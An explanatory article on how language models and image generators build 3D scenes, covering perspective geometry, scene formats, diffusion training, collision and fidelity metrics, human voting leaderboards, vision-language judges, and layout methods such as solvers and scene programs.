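# Language Models, Image Generators and Spatially Coherent 3D Scenes

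## How pictures, 3D scenes and generative models work

Generative models are neural networks that learn from a large collection of text, images or other data and then produce new examples of the same kind. A language model produces text, including computer code. People now use language models to build three-dimensional scenes. The model writes coordinates, or a program that computes them, and ordinary graphics software draws the result. A diffusion model makes a picture more directly, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Either kind of system can return an image that looks right when asked for a small living room with a sofa, a table and two chairs.

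The language model's image is drawn from a written description that includes the sofa's width and its distance from the wall. The software can reuse that description to draw the room from the doorway or the ceiling. The diffusion model returns only a grid of coloured pixels. Its network might represent something like a room internally while it works, but the pixels alone cannot show whether it does. Researchers often ask whether such a network has a world model, which is roughly a representation of a place that can be used to predict what happens when time passes or someone acts. The same question applies to the language model. Its coordinates describe a room, but it may have produced them by reproducing number patterns that are common in its training text.

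### What a camera throws away

The geometry of pictures starts with a pinhole camera. Put the pinhole at the origin and measure X to the side, Y vertically and Z straight ahead into the scene. Light from a point at (X, Y, Z) travels in a straight line through the pinhole and lands on a flat sensor at a distance f, the focal length. The height of the point and its depth form one triangle, the height of its image and the focal length form a smaller one of the same shape, and so (ignoring that the image is upside down) the point lands at

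x = fX/Z,  y = fY/Z.

This is perspective projection. Dividing by Z makes distant things look small, so an object at twice the depth has half the height in the image.

A chair 1 m tall, 2 m from a camera with a focal length of 30 mm, forms an image 30 × 1/2 = 15 mm tall. A chair 2 m tall and 4 m away forms an image of the same height, 30 × 2/4 = 15 mm. If the large chair is an exact enlargement of the small one, the two outlines match everywhere, and no measurement on the photograph can distinguish them. The same is true of a whole room. Multiplying every X, Y and Z by the same number leaves the image unchanged because the number cancels, so a good doll's house can pass for a full-size house in a photograph.

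Scale is only part of the ambiguity. Every point along a ray from the camera lands on the same spot of the sensor, so each visible point could be nearer or farther along its ray without changing the picture. A flat wall and a suitably painted lumpy one can give identical images. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* explains that projection keeps straight lines straight and keeps points on their lines, but preserves little else. It doesn't preserve lengths or angles, and parallel lines generally converge towards a vanishing point. The chapter gives the example of *The Lord of the Rings*, where the film-makers exploited the ambiguity by placing actors at different distances so that Gandalf would tower over the hobbits. Viewers of an ordinary photograph rarely notice the ambiguity because they know roughly how tall familiar objects such as chairs are.

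One of two ways to recover the lost information is to supply the depth. Given Z for a pixel, we can solve the equations for X = xZ/f and Y = yZ/f, which gives the position in space of the point the pixel shows. A depth map is a picture that stores a depth for every pixel. It recovers only the visible surfaces, so the back of the sofa remains unknown.

The other way is to move the camera. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the image of a point at depth Z shifts by fb/Z. For a move of half a metre, the small chair at 2 m shifts by 7.5 mm and the large chair at 4 m by 3.75 mm, so a second photograph can distinguish two scenes that the first could not, provided we know how far the camera moved. In two invented views of one room, every object must likewise shift by the amount its depth requires, a property known as view consistency.

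### Ways of storing a scene

An explicit 3D scene avoids the problem by storing the space itself. Several formats are common, and they differ in what a program can read from them.

A mesh stores surfaces as a list of points in space, called vertices, and a list of which vertices to join into flat faces, usually triangles. A plain box needs eight vertices and twelve triangles, while a carved chair may need many thousands. Additional data attached to the faces describes their colours and materials.

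A voxel grid divides space into small cubes and stores a value for each, such as whether it is full or empty, or its colour and density. It can describe solid interiors as well as surfaces, but it takes a lot of memory. A room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 m, divided into 1 cm cubes, needs 50 million values, most of them for empty air.

Gaussian splats are soft, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that is now standard. Each blob has a centre, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction, which helps with shiny surfaces. The method starts from photographs with known camera positions. It repeatedly draws the blobs from those positions, compares the result with the photographs, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference, adding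 or deleting some in the process. Finished scenes in the paper's tests contained between one and five million blobs. The blobs have no labels showing which object they belong to, so moving a chair in the scene requires first identifying the blobs that make it up.

A scene file describes a scene object by object. One entry might give a chair's name, the mesh to use for it, its position (1.2, 0, 3.0), a rotation of 90 degrees about the vertical axis, and a scale. Changing one of the position numbers moves the chair. Other entries describe lights and cameras. The layout is the part of the file that lists the objects with their sizes, positions and orientations.

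Drawing a picture from any of these is called rendering. For a mesh, the software applies the projection equations to the surfaces and keeps the surface nearest to the camera along each ray. For splats, it blends the blobs in order of depth. All the views agree with one another because they come from the same stored numbers, but this doesn't make the scene correct. If the file puts a chair's legs 10 cm below the floor, every view will show the chair sunk into the floor.

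World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) argues for explicit formats by comparing them to program code. A person can open a 3D scene in familiar tools, correct the geometry and rerun a simulation, much as a programmer can inspect and repair code that a language model wrote. A system that outputs only frames of pixels offers nothing comparable to edit. World Labs sells 3D world generation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the practical difference it describes is real.

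### How a language model writes geometry

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training takes existing text, hides what follows each position, and adjusts the network to reduce

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers add further training after this stage, for instance by rewarding correct answers, but the output still comes one token at a time.

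Scene files and programs are text, so a model that predicts text can write them. Suppose a model is being trained to write the depth of a chair in metres, and the correct digit is 3. The training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to "3". The penalty is the same whether the rest of the probability went to "4" or to "9", although writing 4 would misplace the chair by one metre and writing 9 would misplace it by six. The model can learn that 4 is closer to 3 than 9 is only from patterns in the training text.

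The model can avoid some of this work by writing code. To seat six people at a round table, it can write a loop that advances an angle by 60 degrees and computes each chair's position with a sine and a cosine. The model still has to choose the right method, but the computer does the arithmetic. World Labs compares this to sorting a million numbers, where nobody would ask a language model to write them all out in order when it could write a sorting program. Two extensions of language models matter for building scenes. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can look at a rendering. A coding agent is a language model working in a loop, running the programs it writes and reading the results before it continues.

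### How a diffusion model learns to make pictures

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that most later work builds on. It begins by ruining pictures. Take a training image x₀, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values. Choose a step t at random between 1 and 1,000. Draw a list ε of random numbers of the same length from a bell curve, and mix the two:

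xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ sets the proportions of image and noise. It falls from close to 1 at the first step to close to 0 at the last, on a schedule fixed in advance. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and the noise 0.96. At step 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01, and the result is effectively static.

The network, written ε_θ, receives the spoiled image xₜ and the step number t, and has to estimate the noise that went in. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

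L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

Training adjusts the network slightly to shrink this number, then repeats the procedure with another image, another step and fresh noise.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works down to step zero. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the software subtracts part of that estimate and adds back a little fresh noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, and that the best single guess under a squared loss is their average, which is a blur. Taking many small steps instead forms the picture gradually, with the early steps settling its global structure and the later ones filling in the detail. Lai and colleagues also describe flow matching, a related formulation in which the network learns a velocity that carries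 noise towards data.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes two additions that image generators need to follow written prompts. First, a separate network compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, which saves a lot of computation. Second, the denoising network also receives an encoded version of the caption. Even if the caption contains the word "chair", the loss is still the squared difference between two lists of noise values.

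That loss has no term for depth, objects, cameras or floors, but the network may still learn more than which pixels tend to go together. The training photographs are projections of real places, so the regularities of perspective are present in the pixels, and a network that kept track of which surface is in front of which might estimate the noise better than one that did not. A very large stock of local patterns might also be enough. A network could reach a low loss either way, just as a language model could on scene files with or without a usable representation of the room.

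### Products that combine the two

Someone who asks a chatbot for a picture may be using a language model and an image model at once. OpenAI's current developer documentation describes how a language model such as GPT-6 Astra decides when to call a separate image model and rewrites the user's prompt before passing it on. In its example, the user asks for a cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, Grok does much the same with xAI's image model. This is a very common way to make pictures. OpenAI's image models produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

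The language model gives the image model words, and sometimes images, but no coordinates. If a sofa in the picture blocks the door, the language model may have written a vague or contradictory prompt, or the image model may have failed to follow a good one. The language model's description of the layout in the chat is weak evidence of how the image model arranged the pixels.

Not every image generator is a diffusion model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into the GPT-4o language model. OpenAI calls this design autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, and contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model. OpenAI declined to specify the method behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Findings about diffusion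 models therefore may not apply to the most popular products.

### Reading and changing a network's internal activity

Since the loss doesn't settle the question, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a property such as depth from those numbers. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion, an openly available latent diffusion model, in a version trained without explicit depth information. They trained probes on one set of generated images and tested them on another. They also ran the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights, because a probe with enough numbers to draw on can find accidental correlations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network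 uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations and observing the output. Chen and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different arrangement, for instance with the foreground object further to one side. Then they let the network finish the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. If the object in the finished picture moves to match, the altered activations helped cause its new position. If nothing moves, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in another layer that the researchers didn't change.

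## What makes a 3D scene look right, and how people judge it

Suppose someone photographs a bedroom and asks a system for a 3D version of it, with pictures from several sides. The result can fail any of four largely separate requirements. Physical validity means that solid objects don't pass through one another and that something holds each of them up. View consistency means that all the pictures show the same room. Sensible arrangement means that the room suits its use. For example, a chair should face its desk, and a wardrobe needs space in front for its doors. Reference fidelity means that the scene matches the photograph, or a written request if there is no photograph. Fidelity is somewhat different from the other three, because a coherent room can still be the wrong room, but people who judge a scene usually care about it.

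Each row of this table describes a result that passes one test and fails the other three.

| Test it passes | The result |
|---|---|
| Physical validity | In every picture the furniture stands firmly on the floor and nothing overlaps. The wardrobe changes walls between pictures, the desk chair faces away from the desk, and none of the furniture resembles the photograph. |
| View consistency | One scene file contains a bed sunk into the floor and a wardrobe blocking the door, in a room quite unlike the photograph. All the pictures agree because they come from the same file. |
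| Sensible arrangement | The bed has its head to the wall and a nightstand within reach. The nightstand cuts into the mattress, the window moves from picture to picture, and the photograph showed a bunk bed. |
| Reference fidelity | From the original camera position, the picture matches the photograph exactly. Pictures from elsewhere contradict one another, and they show a lamp hanging in mid-air and an armchair jammed against the door, both outside the photograph's frame. |

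A scene file guarantees view consistency but not the other three properties. Image and video generators guarantee none of the four.

### Measuring collisions, support and fidelity

Given a scene file, a program can check much of physical validity with simple arithmetic. Take a floor plan with a bed measuring 2.0 by 1.6 m, centred at (1.0, 0.8). It extends from 0 to 2.0 m in x and from 0 to 1.6 m in y. A nightstand 0.5 m square, centred at (2.1, 0.3), extends from 1.85 to 2.35 m in x and from 0.05 to 0.55 m in y. The overlap along each axis is the smaller of the two upper ends minus the larger of the two lower ends:

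x: min(2.0, 2.35) − max(0, 1.85) = 0.15 m

y: min(1.6, 0.55) − max(0, 0.05) = 0.50 m

If either number were zero or negative, the two footprints would not overlap. Here both are positive, so the footprints share 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075 square metres, which is 30% of the nightstand's 0.25. The program repeats the calculation for the heights, which also overlap because both pieces stand on the floor, so the pieces collide. Moving the nightstand 15 cm in x removes the overlap. From the far side of the bed, a viewer might not notice the collision, because a nightstand embedded in a mattress looks much like one pushed up against it.

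The calculation treats furniture as boxes aligned with the axes, which causes false alarms. If the nightstand turns by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it grows to 0.71 m on a side, twice the nightstand's area. A chair tucked under a table overlaps the table's box without touching the table. Adhikari, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *iARCS*, counted any overlap between bounding boxes as a collision and applied the rule to 3D-FRONT, a dataset of 6,813 professionally designed rooms. By this measure, 43.12% of the objects collided, and 80.08% of the rooms contained a collision. Some of these collisions are probably real mistakes, since Adhikari and colleagues treat collisions as a flaw that generators learn from the dataset. Even so, a generated room with a 40% collision rate under this rule may be no worse than a professionally designed one.

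Tam, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *SceneEval*, test the meshes themselves for collisions, and they keep each kind of failure separate. They wrote 100 descriptions of homes and annotated each with the objects, attributes and spatial relations it asks for. Their fidelity measures give the percentage of those requests that a scene meets. Other measures cover what people expect without saying it:

- Support: rays cast from each object check whether it rests on the floor, a wall, the ceiling or another object.
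- Navigability: the largest connected piece of free floor, as a share of all the free floor.
- Accessibility: the share of free space beside the parts people use, such as the front of a wardrobe.
- Out of bounds: an object fails if less than 99% of the points sampled on its surface lie above the room's floor.

The results show why a single score would mislead. LayoutGPT, an early system in which a language model writes the layout directly, had the lowest collision rate of the five systems tested (12.96% of objects) and scored 100% for navigability. But 73.31% of its objects were out of bounds, and only 28.63% had proper support. Objects outside the room don't block the floor and are less likely to collide with others, which may account for the good scores. Holodeck, which combines a language model with a program that solves placement constraints, had 1.13% of its objects out of bounds but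 satisfied only 18.91% of the requested relations between objects.

Those systems are old, but current models' scores diverge too. Ye, Mantri and colleagues (2026), in *Code4Scene*, had coding agents build scenes in Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for matching the prompt, 0.797 out of 1, but scored only 0.738 for physical validity. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.749 for matching the prompt and 0.980 for physical validity.

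Reference fidelity can be measured strictly or loosely. In the editing tasks of Ye and colleagues, an agent repairs a damaged copy of a scene, and each restored object must come within 5 cm, 5 degrees and 5% in scale of the original. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026) uses a looser measure, in which a vision-language model compares a picture of the reconstruction with one of the original. To check that model, 15 people rated the reconstructions of 200 scenes from 1 to 5 for overall spatial similarity. The two measures can give different results because scale is ambiguous in perspective pictures. If a room is enlarged by 10% and the camera is moved back in proportion, the image is identical, so viewers would accept the room even though it fails a 5% tolerance.

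### Blind votes and what the ratings mean

Arrangement is harder to measure numerically, and overall quality is harder still, so researchers often ask people to judge. The usual method is a blind pairwise vote. Two systems receive the same prompt, and a voter who doesn't know which system made which scene picks the better one. NVIDIA, which runs voting arenas of this kind, describes them as suited to subjective qualities that have no correct answer. Choosing between two scenes also avoids the inconsistency of numerical ratings, since people who like a scene equally may give it different scores.

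*SceneAgent* (2026) includes a typical small user study. Its 51 participants made 1,860 judgments comparing SceneAgent, a system that builds game scenes, with five competitors. They saw the prompt and a row of rendered views for each scene, in random order, and chose the scene that was more plausible and closer to the prompt. "No preference" counted as half a win.

Public voting sites apply the same method to many models at once. MC-Bench, an early one, drew wide attention in March 2025, when its founder, Adi Singh, was in the last year of high school. Language models write code that builds a structure in Minecraft, a game whose world consists of cubes, and visitors vote before learning which model built what (Digital Watch, *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests*). Silberling (2025) reported in *A high schooler built a website that lets you challenge AI models* that volunteers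 developed the site with support from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to FavTutor, visitors had voted on more than 10,000 builds by 15 March 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with a win rate of 86%.

A raw win rate like this depends on the opponents. A model that mostly meets weak rivals can reach 86% without being especially good. Rating systems from chess correct for the difference. Under the best known, Elo, each contestant has a number R, and A's expected share of votes against B is

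E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 1600 should therefore win about 76% of votes against one rated 1400. After each vote, the site adjusts both ratings in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 32 points, the favourite gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. A later system, Glicko, also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

*MineBench* (Alam) ranks models in another Minecraft-like contest with a Glicko-style rating system. Models receive a prompt such as "a medieval castle with four towers" and write the coordinates of the blocks as text. In a second mode they can call simple commands that place a block, a box or a line, which makes larger builds possible. The public table orders models by a cautious score, the rating minus twice its uncertainty. A model rated 1700 with an uncertainty of 100 therefore scores 1500 and ranks below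 one rated 1600 with an uncertainty of 20, which scores 1560.

Voters on MineBench can also answer that both builds are bad, but this doesn't change the ratings because it favours neither model. As a result, a leaderboard of excellent builders could look exactly like a leaderboard of terrible ones. Alam also argues that the leaderboard tracks models' general intelligence. His evidence, which he calls anecdotal, is that the order matches what most people observe when they use the models.

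VoxelBench, a similar voting site for structures made of voxels, has produced a much larger gap. A mirrored copy of its image table, dated 12 November 2026, has GPT-6.1 Sol at 2260 and the next model at 1535. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 725 points implies an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−725/400)) ≈ 0.985,

or a little over 98 votes in every 100. That is a huge lead over the other contestants. It doesn't follow that 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's builds are correct, since a build with a floating roof still wins if its rival looks worse. The ratings also have no fixed zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave all the predictions as they were, so 2260 can't show how close the model is to a skilled human builder unless human builders enter the same contest.

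The builds on these sites are mostly single structures, while the *LLM 3D Worlds Arena* compares whole environments, in formats including meshes and Gaussian splats. Visitors can orbit each world or fly through it, so they are more likely to find faults that a fixed picture would hide. They then answer "Which world feels more complete, coherent, and worth exploring?" They can choose either world, declare a tie, or skip the vote and see the names. The leaderboard ranks entries only against one another.

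That question combines three qualities in one vote. A large, handsome world with an inaccessible staircase might beat a small one where everything works, and the vote wouldn't show why. *SceneCode* (2026) tested a system of the same name that writes scenes as programs. Participants preferred its rooms to those of a rival, SceneSmith, in 63.3% of 90 comparisons, but the same participants rated its rooms 0.34 points lower for realism on a five-point scale. Appearance can still influence preference, however. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) collected 123,243 votes on single 3D objects made from images and found that people's choices were influenced by visual features such as texture.

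Asking separate questions helps only if people can keep their answers separate. *PreferenceScene* (2026) asked 20 participants to compare rooms designed for a described person. They chose which room better suited that person's taste and which was better designed regardless of taste. PreferenceScene's rooms won 79.7% of the votes on taste and 80.8% on design. Its rooms may have been better on both counts by a similar margin, but participants could also have answered both questions from a general impression of each room.

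### Comparisons with scenes made by people

A fair test of whether AI systems match human designers would give both the same briefs, tools and time limits, and would ask voters to compare the results without knowing who or what made them. The available studies only partly meet these conditions.

Adhikari and colleagues compared generated rooms with designers' rooms from the 3D-FRONT dataset. For each of three tasks, such as a bedroom with a working study area, 21 people picked the ten best of 40 rooms, 20 of each kind. But the designers had never seen the tasks. The researchers had searched the dataset for rooms that happened to qualify, and for the study area only 1.04% did. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how generated rooms compare with rooms designed for the task.

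In *Imaginarium* (2025), twenty professional artists, each with at least three years' experience, rated rooms for composition, logic and aesthetic appeal. The system's rooms averaged 3.34 out of 5, which the paper describes as on par with professional standards or slightly better. That score is somewhat above the middle of the scale, but supporting the claim about professionals would require the same artists to rate professionals' rooms without knowing who made them.

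Researchers more often use human work to create test tasks than to compare it with the models' work. *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew its tasks from a collection of about 7,000 buildings by Minecraft players. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the models' plans for the open-ended tasks, so GPT-4o's overall score of 41.02 out of 100 doesn't measure how it compares with the players. Ye and colleagues also used scenes assembled by people to write their construction prompts, but they didn't grade the agents on similarity to the originals because many different scenes can satisfy a prompt.

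### Automatic judges

Votes are slow to collect, so many researchers ask a vision-language model to score rendered images instead. *ScenePilot* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge. The model receives one rendered image and the task, and returns whole numbers from 1 to 10 for layout, relations and completeness. A score of 9 or 10 means that "all or nearly all visible requirements are met." Because the judge considers only what is visible, the nightstand embedded in the bed doesn't lower the score if the overlap is hidden from the camera.

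Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *SceneCritic*, measured how much a judge's scores depend on the viewpoint. In one example, the judge gave the same music room with nine objects 75% from one viewpoint and 55% from another. They then rendered rooms from three older generators and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score them from above and from the left, right and front. Moving from the top view to the left view changed the orientation score of one generator's rooms by almost 19 points out of 100, a figure converted from the variances they report. Scoring the same picture twice could change the score for sensible content by nearly 9 points. They add, citing earlier work, that small changes in the prompt's wording can alter scores substantially.

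Errors of this size can change a ranking. When the generators used the language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge's average scores ranged from 55.79 for LayoutVLM to 59.46 for Holodeck, a spread of less than four points.

Their alternative, SceneCritic, reads the layout instead of looking at pictures. It compares the layout with statistics on how large each kind of object usually is, which objects appear together, and which way they face, drawn from designed rooms, scans of real rooms and annotated photographs. A program can then report that a particular desk has its back to the room or that a table is too small. SceneCritic gave LayoutVLM 80.32, the highest score among the same three generators, whereas the picture-based judge had ranked it last.

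Sengupta and colleagues tested which evaluator was closer to human opinion by collecting 594 judgments from 16 people, who compared rooms for content, orientation and overlap.

| Agreement with people | Easy rooms | Complex rooms |
|---|---|---|
| SceneCritic | 94.44% | 83.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from pictures | 58.82% | 47.06% |

A coin toss between two rooms would agree about half the time, so the picture-based judge did little better than chance on easy rooms and no better on complex ones. The percentages seem to rest on few comparisons, since they match 17 and 15 out of 18 for SceneCritic and 10 and 8 out of 17 for Gemini. This suggests that Sengupta and colleagues pooled the individual judgments before counting agreement. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but changing one comparison would move a figure by more than five percentage points.

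SceneCritic is also biased toward typical layouts. A bed in the middle of a studio flat may suit its owner but still break a rule learned from thousands of beds placed against walls. SceneCritic also checks only a floor plan with objects shown as boxes, so it can't detect an ugly texture or a chair with a missing leg.

Other studies have found picture-based judges much steadier. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) repeated its evaluation three times on 15 scenes and found only small changes, and two vision-language models showed the same trends across three datasets. This is good evidence that the judges are consistent but weaker evidence that they are accurate, since two models given the same pictures can overlook the same hidden collision.

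It also matters whether the judge has to rank systems or individual scenes, because averaging over many scenes cancels out many of the judge's errors. *Global-Local Monte Carlo Tree Search in Vision-Language Models* (June 2026) gives average scores from people and from a model for five systems. The two sets of scores give the same order for nine of the ten pairs of systems. The gaps between systems agree less well. LayoutVLM is 11 points behind the next lowest system in the human scores (48.9 against 59.9), but only about one point behind in the model's (61.2 against 62.3). The human scores come from rankings, so the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

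The errors remain for single scenes. *PreferenceScene* compared its automatic judge with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau for realism was 0.17, which without ties would mean agreement on fewer than 60% of pairs. People don't agree perfectly either, so *PreferenceScene* also compared two random halves of the human raters, and their tau for realism was 0.53. The judge did better on how well a room followed the instructions, with a tau of 0.36, compared with 0.48 between the two halves.

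The judge that Ye and colleagues built comes closest to human raters, and it works differently from the one in *ScenePilot*. Their software finds the objects mentioned in a requirement and renders clear views of them before the vision-language model decides whether the requirement is met. On held-out prompts, this judge agreed with individual people's preferences 79.37% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80.95% of the time. Ye and colleagues caution that they had used the full set of human ratings while developing the judge, so the test material wasn't entirely unseen. A judge developed to match people's ratings will also miss problems that people miss, including collisions they can't see. To check whether objects are supported or collide, Ye and colleagues use the positions stored in the game engine instead of images.

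## How a language model builds a 3D scene

Suppose someone asks for a small bedroom, 4 by 3 m, with a double bed, a nightstand with a lamp on it, a wardrobe, and a desk with a chair. A system has to choose the objects, work out the layout, and find or generate a mesh for each object. In most systems, the language model chooses the objects and a library of ready-made 3D models supplies the meshes. The furniture therefore looks convincing largely because of the library, and the renderer keeps different views of the room consistent. The methods differ mainly in how much of the layout comes from the language model and how much from other software.

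In the simplified examples below, x runs from west to east along the 4 m side of the room, y from south to north along the 3 m side, and z upwards. The bed is 2.0 m long, 1.6 m wide and 0.5 m high, with its headboard against the west wall. The nightstand is a cube, 0.5 m on each side.

### Writing the coordinates directly

The most direct method is for the language model to write the numbers itself:

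```
bed         size 2.0 x 1.6 x 0.5   centre (1.00, 1.50, 0.25)   facing east
nightstand  size 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5   centre (0.25, 0.45, 0.25)   facing east
lamp        size 0.2 x 0.2 x 0.4   centre (0.25, 0.45, 0.70)   facing east
```

The nightstand's y value of 0.45 is correct because the south edge of the bed is at 1.50 − 0.80 = 0.70 and half the nightstand's width is 0.25. The list doesn't record this connection, so the model has to get the subtraction right. If it writes 0.60 instead, the nightstand cuts 15 cm into the mattress. With this method, the language model determines both the arrangement and whether it is physically valid.

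LayoutGPT (2023) worked this way. It looked up similar rooms in a database and put them in the prompt as examples, in a format borrowed from web page styling. Tam and colleagues found that most of the objects it placed were out of bounds, partly because the language models of the time were weaker. *R3L* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested an adapted version of LayoutGPT with GPT-5 and found only 8.1% of objects out of bounds and 4.3% in collisions. The test rooms were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly, but LayoutGPT has no solver that could account for the improvement.

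*Text-to-Scene with Large Reasoning Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, Reason-3D, which splits the work into smaller steps. The language model first picks objects from a library by their written descriptions. It writes out what the request implies, for instance that the lamp belongs on the nightstand, and chooses an order in which the nightstand comes before the lamp. It then places one object at a time, using the sizes and positions of the boxes around earlier objects, without seeing a picture. Afterwards, ordinary software lists every pair of overlapping boxes but moves nothing. The model goes through the objects again, decides which overlaps need fixing, and moves objects to fix them. It can leave some overlaps alone, such as a bin under a table. The software also works out how much space each object occupies after rotation, which helped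 the model considerably.

Reason-3D depends on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. When Berdoz and colleagues tested it with different language models, GPT-o3 outperformed GPT-4.1 in every comparison. GPT-o3 generated about 35,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-4.1.

In a study with 60 people, Reason-3D won 95.2% of comparisons with Holodeck and 98.4% of those with LayoutVLM, two systems that use solvers. Some of the lead over Holodeck may come from the choice of furniture. In a separate test with 12 objects, Holodeck's search ranked the right object first only 7% of the time, compared with 75% for Reason-3D. LayoutVLM received the objects Reason-3D had picked, so that comparison is better evidence about layout.

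### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

In the second method, the language model writes relations and no final coordinates:

```
next_to_wall(bed, WEST, 0)
adjacent(nightstand, bed, SOUTH, WEST)
on(lamp, nightstand)
next_to_wall(wardrobe, NORTH, 0)
facing(chair, desk)
```

The second line puts the nightstand on the south side of the bed, level with its west end. The commands come from a scene language described in *Imperative vs. Declarative Programming Paradigms for Open-Universe Scene Generation* (Gumin, Ganeshan and colleagues, 2025). The language is based on the idea that a language model should handle statements like "the lamp is on the table" more easily than exact numbers.

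A separate program, the solver, then looks for positions that satisfy the relations. Holodeck's solver divides the floor into a grid and searches the grid positions, backtracking when it has no valid positions left to try. LayoutVLM uses a vision-language model to produce rough coordinates as well as relations. Its solver gives each broken relation a penalty and shifts the objects gradually to reduce the total. The result depends on the starting coordinates, and a wrong relation can move objects to the wrong place.

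Here the language model supplies the arrangement, and the solver supplies most of the physical validity. The solver can also undo some of the arrangement. LayoutVLM drops conflicting relations, according to Gu and colleagues, and Holodeck's grid leaves out many positions that would suit the request better. In *SpatialGrammar*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no collisions in Holodeck's rooms with several objects, but the rooms met only 55% of the requirements in the prompts. They suspect that Holodeck avoided collisions partly by leaving out requested objects.

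### Placing objects one after another with a program

A program can keep the relations and still produce exact coordinates:

```
bed.min.x = scene.min.x
bed.center.y = scene.center.y
nightstand.min.x = scene.min.x
nightstand.center.y = bed.min.y - 0.1
lamp.min.z = nightstand.max.z
```

Here min and max are the lower and upper edges of an object along an axis. The program places each object relative to the room or to earlier objects, so if the bed moves, the nightstand moves with it. Programmers call this style imperative because the code is a sequence of instructions. A list of relations for a solver is declarative, meaning that it describes the desired result without specifying how to reach it.

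The 0.1 in the fourth line of the program should be at least 0.25, half the width of the nightstand. Because it is too small, the nightstand again cuts 15 cm into the bed. In *Procedural Scene Programs for Open-Universe Scene Generation*, the published version of the same study, Gumin, Han and colleagues (2025) found that most of the language model's errors were wrong numbers like this one or wrong facing directions. They therefore added a correction step that edits only numbers and directions, without calling the language model again.

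The step starts by measuring how bad the layout is. The loss adds up how far objects stick out of the room, how much they overlap, and how far they are from the floor, furniture or wall that should support them. For each overlapping pair, it takes the cube root of the shared volume. The search then minimises the loss plus a charge for moving things,

f = loss + Σ Vᵢ · dᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the volume of object i and dᵢ is the distance it has moved from its original place. The nightstand and the bed share 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375 cubic metres, so the loss is about 0.33. Moving the nightstand 15 cm removes the overlap at a charge of 0.125 × 0.15, or about 0.02. Moving the bed 15 cm would cost 1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24, which is why the search tends to leave large furniture alone.

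In each round, the search tries ten random changes to every number in the program, multiplying it by a factor between a quarter and four and sometimes reversing the sign. It also tries all four compass directions for every facing instruction. It keeps only the best change, runs the program again, and stops when no change helps much. For example, changing 0.1 to 0.26 would repair the bedroom. Scenes needed about seven changes on average.

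In this method, the language model arranges the scene and makes a first attempt at physical validity. The correction step then reduces the average number of physical errors per scene from 12.3 to 1.1.

### Do people prefer step-by-step placement?

Gumin and colleagues compared the imperative method with two declarative ones on 70 prompts, from a spacious kitchen to a medieval village square. The declarative methods were Holodeck's layout module and DeclBase, an earlier system by several of the same researchers. All three methods received the same room dimensions and objects, and could turn objects only in the four compass directions. The pictures showed the objects as coloured boxes, with names that appeared under the mouse pointer, so that attractive furniture couldn't influence the choice.

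Ten university students judged the scenes, five for each comparison. Each student saw all 70 pairs in random left-right order and had to choose the better scene based on its plausibility and fit to the prompt. A majority vote decided each pair. The imperative method won 82.9% of the scenes against DeclBase (58 of 70, given as 82% in the abstract) and 94.3% against Holodeck (66 of 70). The students largely agreed. The vote was unanimous on 51 scenes against Holodeck, and the student who chose the imperative layout least often against DeclBase still chose it 48 times.

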